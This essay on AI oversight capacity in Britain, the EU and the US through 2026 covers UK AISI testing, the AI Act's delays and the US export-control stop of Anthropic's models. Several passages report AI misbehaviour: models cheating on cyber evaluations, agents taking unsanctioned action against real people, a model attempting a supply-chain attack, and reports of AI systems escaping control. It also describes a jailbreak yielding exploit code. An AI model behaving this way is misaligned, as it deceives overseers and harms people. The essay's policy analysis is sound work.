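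The AI Security Institute hired quickly. According to its progress reports, 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and early February 2024, and the technical team had passed 30 by May. In the winter of 2023–24, within ten months of the taskforce's announcement, the institute also began testing models before their release.

The institute may have run its first test before it could test models competently. It published its first technical results in May 2024, covering the cyber, chemical and biological abilities of leading models. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. Depending on which of these evaluations counts as the first competent one, the lead time was between 10 and 19 months. That fits the rough estimate of a year or two for a body that only tests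 models.

| Period | Funding | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Initial £100 million for the taskforce | 23 researchers joined between October and early February |
| 2024 | Annual funding promised until 2030 | More than 30 by May |
| 2025 to 2026 | £66 million a year | More than 100 |
| October 2026 | Additional £120 million announced | Still recruiting |

The extra money, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced, equals almost two years of the existing budget.

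The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had unusual freedom in hiring. It says it has "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup. Its job adverts have offered up to about £145,000 for the most senior technical posts, roughly half of it as an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. AI companies pay far more, but the institute has still recruited some of their senior people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that other countries have begun to treat the institute as a model.

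Like the Vaccine Taskforce, UK AISI grew fast by hiring people who already knew the subject. Britain had an advantage because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, with several strong universities nearby. Another government with the same budget might take longer, and if ten governments tried at once, they would mostly compete for the same few hundred people.

Unlike the wartime price controllers, the institute has also kept its political backing, serving under three prime ministers from two parties. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's parent department, and peers demanded to know what would happen to AI funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Three months later the institute got its extra £120 million. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, has credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with creating the institute and calls it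 "a global asset".

### What the testers can do

In its first two years, the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It recently designed a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a well-defended business without help. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

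On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do.

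Very few public bodies could have run this test. It needed people who understand both corporate networks and frontier models, and a company willing to supply a model with its safeguards off. The result was clear enough to act on, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test had at least one mistake, a setup error that gave the models more initial access than intended. But on this evidence, Britain went from almost no capacity to test frontier models to some of the best in the world in about three and a half years.

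UK AISI's work doesn't get easier with practice, because many of its tests are useful for only months. It had expected the Zero Energy test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, so the institute will probably need a harder one soon. In July 2026 it also reported finding models that cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

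The institute has had a serious failure of its own. In 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. The institute published an incident report. At the start of October it described its new security measures and the remaining work, and later that month it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. More money in 2023 would probably not have prevented the failure, because no agent at that time could have acted this way. Publishing the failure may have helped the institute's credibility, but the episode shows that even a well-funded tester with several years' experience is still learning how to test safely.

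### Access by consent

The institute "is not a regulator", according to its founding document. It does not certify models as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the institute has relied on similar goodwill since.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examines this arrangement. The MPs admire the institute, but they point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents or give access to a model before release. It also gives the government no way to act when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The MPs list ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to restrict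 or halt its deployment.

There is a good case for voluntary access. OpenAI let UK AISI test its most capable public model with the safeguards off, and a law might not have produced anything better. Companies that cooperate by choice can share unfinished work and discuss problems frankly, while companies under a legal duty may send only what their lawyers consider sufficient. UK AISI also doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. This year it found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

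Voluntary access is weakest when it matters most, though, because a company has the least reason to share a model when it suspects the tests will go badly or when a rival is about to launch. Companies can also control what the public learns. When Burnham appeared before senior MPs on 30 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. If UK AISI had judged GPT-6.2 Astra too dangerous to release, it could only have told OpenAI and the government.

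### The British bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, made a similar commitment. By October 2026 the government had introduced no such bill, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government power to make some AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

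Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Nine days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no timetable (Narayan, 2026). In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

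Burnham's announcement on 30 November did not include an AI bill either. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and UK AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The government plans to pass a cyber security bill that will cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the bill is about defending computer systems, not the safety of AI models.

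Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that international agreement will come before any dedicated British law. A reasonable argument for this order is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and the Commons committee notes that they are outside British jurisdiction. A British stop order could not halt training in Texas. But even without a treaty, it could keep a model off the British market, and Parliament could require access to models as a condition of sale there.

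Britain's power to order a stop is mandate-limited, in the terms used earlier, because only Parliament can grant it. A lack of time to mature seems unlikely to explain this delay. UK AISI has been able to advise on a bill since at least 2024, but in two and a half years of growing expertise it has gained no legal power. It clearly has ministers' attention. Burnham read the MPs parts of a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

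A British law would still have to define how much risk is unacceptable, which would be difficult. The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or threshold for unacceptable risk. Without these, a minister who received the power to stop a model next month might not know what test result should trigger its use. The committee thinks elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept, and they could do so fairly soon. It would take longer to turn that decision into a measurement that testers can make and courts will respect.

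### The European AI Office

The EU started with the AI Act, which its executive, the European Commission, proposed in 2021. Legislators adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The Commission had created the EU AI Office a few months earlier, largely by reorganising an existing directorate, so many of the office's first officials came from there.

When the Commission launched the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. About a year later there were roughly 125. That total overstates the office's capacity to supervise frontier AI, because many of these people work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the Act. The office probably has far fewer people who can test a frontier model than UK AISI does. EU institutions also normally hire only EU citizens and pay them on fixed scales, which rules out many candidates whom the UK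 could consider.

The office's first big task was a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's binding duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and summer 2025, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

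The AI Office could not enforce those duties until its powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, reported before the start date that enforcement was still on track, although the EU was postponing other parts of the Act. The rules for general-purpose models did not change either, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

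The EU legislated for a two-year lead time between the Act's entry into force and the first enforcement, and kept to it. That does not show whether the office can use its powers well. By December 2026 it had held them for only four months, less time than England's building regulator needed to find out that its process did not work.

### Standards and authorities that came late

The rest of the AI Act has gone less well. Its "high-risk" rules cover AI systems for tasks such as screening CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications. These rules are the Act's closest equivalent to routine inspection, though the systems they cover are mostly not frontier models.

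*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains that public authorities do not approve each high-risk system before it goes on sale. The Act's method comes from European product safety law, in which a company assesses its own product, usually against an agreed technical standard, and declares that it conforms. The company may choose another way to show compliance, but without standards, companies and inspectors have to guess what "accurate" or "robust" means in practice.

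In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the Act's technical standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* described the work as still going on in mid-2026. The committees had to write requirements for a law that was changing as they worked, and to cover fundamental rights, which engineers who normally deal with machinery have little experience of measuring. Of the delays in building AI oversight since 2023, this one best supports the view that regulators need time, because the drafters had a formal request and a deadline for more than three years.

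The procedure slowed the European standards, which require consensus among national delegations and volunteers, many of whom work for the affected companies. Appointed experts wrote the Code of Practice in less than a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the standards committees, because the code is looser and applies to a small number of developers, while the standards must work for thousands of very different products. Still, the Commission could have written "common specifications" itself if the standards were late, which might have been quicker and would certainly have been more controversial.

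The delay in naming national authorities had much less to do with technology. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to choose the bodies that would enforce the Act within its borders, and many missed the deadline. Ministers had to settle which existing regulator would get the job and the budget, and many countries also had to pass a law. The Act itself may also have caused some confusion about who was responsible for what, since a later amendment clarified the division of powers between supervisors, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

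The regulatory sandboxes fell behind too. Every member state was supposed to have one by August 2026. By 2024, 19 of the 27 already had sandboxes for financial technology, so most governments had some experience. That experience may not have transferred well, because a financial regulator knows the rules it is supervising, whereas an AI sandbox has to deal with health, safety and fundamental rights across many industries. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* also warns that 27 sandboxes could interpret the Act differently, and that companies might then choose the most lenient one.

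### The postponement of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The AI part appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

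| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date in force as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

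Danish Standards gives a technical reason for the postponement, which is that companies should have standards and guidelines before the duties apply to them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the package was also meant to reduce the regulatory burden. Besides changing the dates, it made three changes unrelated to the late standards. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery under separate rules and extended small-business exemptions to somewhat larger firms.

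The package also strengthened some regulation. It banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, effective December 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The legislators seem to have had several motives, and the delay in standards gave them a good reason to act on all of them at once.

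The amendments passed in just over eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. Amending a law is easier than writing one, and lawmakers knew the August deadline was approaching. Even so, the EU can evidently legislate quite fast when enough governments agree.

### Britain and the EU on the four tasks

| Task | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a stop | No statutory power over frontier models | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market since August 2026 |
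| Testing a model | Strong expertise; access depends on companies' consent | Legal right to evaluate models since August 2026; probably fewer testers |
| Routine inspection and licensing | None for frontier models | No licensing; national checks on stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Writing durable rules | No frontier AI law; international standards proposed | Law and Code of Practice in place; high-risk standards late |

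For the first two tasks, each government got roughly the capacity it had paid for or legislated for. Britain funded testers and had them working within a year. The EU gave itself the power to issue stop orders by law, and that power took effect on the planned date. Neither has yet ordered an unwilling developer to withdraw a frontier model, so the European power may be weaker in practice than on paper. A company that thinks the AI Office has misread the evidence can challenge its decision in court, and the office has no past decisions to cite in its defence.

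A political decision could quickly supply much of what is missing in these two tasks. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. An agreement between the UK and the EU could therefore give the EU experienced testers before it has trained its own. Parliament could give UK AISI a right of access by passing a short bill, and could copy parts of the European law rather than draft everything from scratch.

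The European Union has had a legal mandate and has worked on routine inspection and detailed standards since 2023, but it still had to delay them. This was partly because ministers were slow or wanted lighter rules, and partly because nobody had written down how to measure whether an AI system respects people's rights. Better-paid drafters and a smaller committee might have saved a year or more, but they would still have had to work out the measurements. Britain has not started on licensing and would face the same problem as soon as its bill became law.

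## What do United States actions in 2026 show about mandate and capacity?

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in 2023. The British institute now has more than 100 technical staff and is due to receive another £120 million, while the American one, CAISI, has an acting director and has stopped publishing its reports. Both have had three years, so time alone can't explain the difference. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable AI models within hours, which no British minister has the legal power to do.

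### Three names in three years

The Biden administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute's staff see major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public results.

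In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, shifted the institute's focus to national security risks and foreign AI systems. By October 2026 it had its present name, which includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, compare American systems with foreign ones, and help to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The staff still depend on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models.

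CAISI's leadership has changed even more often than its name. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then changed its mind before he had finished onboarding. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department said his replacement, Chris Fall, had the scientific leadership the job needed. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned from CAISI after three months, as Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. NIST's director has since also served as CAISI's acting head.

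It is unclear when CAISI stopped publishing. In a letter of 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had ordered it to stop. But CAISI's website lists a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model, so the halt either came later or did not cover every model. Budd argued that CAISI had warned businesses in its published work about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reported that the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. Officials may have wanted to keep sensitive cyber results from attackers, but that would not justify withholding everything.

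In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

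Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. Both effects are possible. Political backing is the part of a mandate CAISSI has most obviously lacked, but it also needs credibility, and outsiders can't easily trust test results they never see.

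### What would a well-funded CAISSI cost?

The think tank IFP has estimated the cost of the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended for CAISI but did not legally require. In the table, "basic" testing means core tests of new American and foreign models, with little capacity for anything else.

| Annual funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
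| The same, with half of a two-year government loan | About $15 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for basic testing | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the tasks in the plan | $84 million |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to establish CAISSI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. FedScoop also reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports giving it more resources, as does OpenAI, a leading AI company, which has asked for them. Given this support, the small budget is probably not due to organised opposition. Congress and the administration may have had other priorities.

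IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. This comparison is misleading, because a test doesn't cost more when the government that runs it is larger. But IFP's $84 million figure could still be too low, because IFP assumes that most tests will last for many years without major changes. UK AISI's hardest cyber test took five months to build, and new models beat it much sooner than the institute had expected.

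The lack of preparation had consequences in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IFP says the government had more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. The White House still had to assemble a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the federal agency that helps defend power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks still had no access to the model, although the government had had enough time to arrange it in advance.

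A Pentagon office has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Defense Department asked it in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to a GAO audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A national shortage of AI experts alone is unlikely to explain this, since UK AISI hired 23 researchers in about four months. Low pay, slow clearances or a lack of interest from senior officials could each have kept the other seven posts empty. The office had a formal task and permission to hire, but these were evidently not enough to fill its posts.

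CAISI has still done useful work with its small budget. Its staff tested an upgraded Claude model jointly with UK AISI in 2024, and have since studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations. More money would therefore probably produce more testing within a year or two, as it did in Britain. Rebuilding a stable institution could take longer, because good researchers may hesitate to join a body that has had two heads since April and still has no permanent one.

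### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones the framework covered. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not define the models it covered, provided no new money, and left unclear which agencies would do the technical work.

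Ten days later the government used a much stronger power.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access; Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request |
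| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | News reports say the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

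Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

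The government could act this quickly because it already had export-control law and an office that applied it. The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. The department did not have to write a general rule first. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

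The order's legal basis is less secure than the department's speed suggests. One open question, raised in the Harvard essay, is whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, so the episode did not settle the question. A company might have challenged the order in court if it had more to lose or if the ban had lasted longer.

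It is also doubtful that officials used the power well. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had intelligence that it could not share. But a team with access to the models can fairly easily check whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new, by giving the older ones the same task. CAISI belongs to the same department as the export-control office, so officials could have asked it to run this check before they sent their letter, but the public record does not show whether they did.

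A mistaken stop also does harm. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A defender of the order could argue that a few weeks without a new model is worth accepting to keep it from a hostile intelligence service. That argument is stronger if officials can find out within days whether the danger is real.

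### Why did the models come back?

The government has given two main reasons for restoring the models. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and found suitable safeguards in place for Mythos 5. In the letter of 30 June, the government relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with officials on its model releases, and disclose malicious use, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

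Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These accounts describe promises and a new judgement about risk, but no test result that another company could aim for.

Anthropic did change its product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to the company, CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the improvement may have mattered less to the decision than the promises did. CAISSI could settle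 this by publishing its test results.

Anthropic itself says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started to draft one that scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much can an attacker do with it that existing tools don't allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
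- How easily could someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. But a government can't leave that judgement to the company whose product is at stake. It needs testers who can score the jailbreak themselves and someone to decide what score justifies a withdrawal. Officials could stop the models without either, but they needed both to explain why the models were safe to bring back.

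Anthropic has also promised government testers earlier access, computing power and help from its staff. This support would be valuable to a centre with CAISSI's budget, and it could arrive much sooner than money from Congress. It would also make CAISSI more dependent on a company it is supposed to assess.

### Licensing without published rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. The government had not issued OpenAI a formal order, but OpenAI had just seen one affect a competitor.

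*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day GPT-5.6 was released. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, close to its 60-day deadline, and declined to publish it.

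In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because UK AISI depends on American companies for access. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles give one critic's view and do not independently confirm each other.

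The government can reasonably keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, and a detailed list of cyber tasks might help attackers. The case is much weaker for hiding which models need review, how long a review takes, or how a company can object. Unless those rules are public, nobody outside the government can check whether it treats two companies alike. This is a particular concern because the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

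The critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. In a think-tank article, Conner says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. The critics object to how officials used the power, especially the lack of published criteria.

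In the summer of 2026, the administration handled two companies' models within a month, each by negotiation. This falls short of routine licensing, in which an agency treats many similar cases alike. The administration may have built more capacity than these two cases show, since the NSA has far more money and cyber expertise than CAISI. But the NSA's testing is classified, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

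### A pact, a task force and a reserve

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and carry out "tremendous self-policing". A pact needs no new law, and the companies understand their own systems better than any official does. It also fits the administration's view, stated in the June order, that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. But the administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. CAISI would be an obvious choice for that work, but it lacks the staff.

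Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, days after meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and is also the White House's new "AI czar", responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so the deadline is early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The White House says the force will secure continued American leadership in AI, and has asked the president's council of science advisers for a separate report on risks.

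The White House and the Commerce Department had been struggling to run CAISSI together, and a single coordinator could solve that problem. The report could also lead to a larger budget or a new law. But it will not add any testers by itself, and the government's July 2025 plan already listed tasks for CAISSI.

The plan for a reserve of experts addresses the staff shortage more directly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires officials to start work within 120 days on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who could help with AI emergencies. It also requires agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers. The aim is to recruit the best technical people from companies and universities without employing them all permanently. The administration has thus adopted something close to the reserve corps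 that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2025, one of the more ambitious ideas for building surge capacity.

The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, but officials could have met it without recruiting anyone, because the memorandum only requires them to "initiate efforts". ARI, an AI policy group, warns in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve has no money of its own and no basis in statute, so the next president could drop it. ARI wants Congress to create a reserve whose members already hold security clearances. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and also lists clearance times among the obstacles.

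A reserve of this kind would have been useful on 12 June, when officials had to judge a jailbreak report quickly. Its members could have helped only if they already had clearances and access to Fable 5 and already knew how to test it. The government would have to pay for that preparation in years without emergencies, when a reserve is easiest to cut.

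## Where does a political mandate come from, and would a pause supply it?

CAISSI has stayed small even though hardly anyone openly argues that it should. In most of the explanations political scientists have offered for weak agencies, mandate and capacity affect each other, so a weak agency struggles to win the powers and money that would make it stronger. Supporters of a pause hope it would break this cycle, but a pause could also use up political support that a regulator needs.

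### Why lawmakers give little to weak agencies

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, studied this problem in countries with weak civil services. They concluded that politicians there are trapped, because they have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or other institutions it depends on, such as the courts. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, apply a closely related model to American politics. It works like this:

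1. The legislature decides whether to pass a law, which sets a range of acceptable outcomes. The president can veto it. If no law passes, the current policy continues.
2. An official tries to carry out the law, but also has a preferred outcome, which may lie outside the range.
3. The result misses the official's target by a random amount, up to a maximum of Ω in either direction. Small misses are likelier than large ones. A high Ω means an incompetent agency.
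4. If the result falls outside the range, the official risks a penalty, even if the miss was an accident.

Courts, the president or the legislature may also override the result. Everyone's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the outcome they wanted.

Incompetence makes new laws less attractive in two ways. Huber and McCarty call the simpler one the "efficiency effect". When the lawmakers, the president and the official all want the same outcome and nobody overrides the result, the random misses still cause an average loss of Ω²/6. A new law is therefore an improvement only if current policy is more than about 0.41Ω away from that outcome. If it is one unit away, a law is worth passing when Ω is 2 but not when Ω is 3.

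The "compliance effect" is less obvious. A competent official can be nearly certain of avoiding a penalty by aiming well inside the legal range, but one who often misses gains much less safety that way and so has less reason to give up a preferred outcome. When penalties are fairly small, doubling Ω halves how far any law can move the official from that preference. The law is then worth less to lawmakers because they have to allow such officials more freedom.

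Judging by the numbers above, one reason for the trap may be that the first reductions in Ω bring no immediate benefit. If Ω is 5 and the current policy is one unit from the ideal, a new law still isn't worth passing after Ω falls to 4. The benefit begins only when Ω falls below about 2.4, and the politicians who paid for the first improvements may have left office by then.

American history fits the theory loosely. In the decade before the Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, which began to replace political appointments with merit-based ones, each Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code. In the following decade, each made about 340. By 1920, when the merit rules covered 80% of federal staff, the figure had passed 1,300. Huber and McCarty warn that this is not hard evidence of a causal link, and an industrialising country would have needed more laws anyway.

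A member of Congress might well doubt that CAISI could license frontier models competently, and so see little reason to fund a licensing agency. But the model fits AI oversight imperfectly, because it assumes that lawmakers and officials know equally well which policies would work. Governments want AI testers largely because lawmakers don't know this. Britain also escaped the trap quite easily by funding a taskforce that had barely any staff, though UK AISI has not gained any legal powers from the resulting expertise.

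*Trust and Policy Capacity* (Sisak and Swank, 2025; revised 2026) offers a newer model, based on trust between politicians and officials. Officials work hard on proposals they expect politicians to use, which gives politicians good reason to accept proposals they can't judge for themselves. If officials expect rejection, they make little effort, and politicians are then right to reject the results. Either pattern can sustain itself. In a polarised country, politicians sceptical of government intervention may even appoint less capable officials to keep capacity low. There is no evidence that anyone did this to CAISSI, but its testers could easily lose motivation if nobody publishes or acts on their work.

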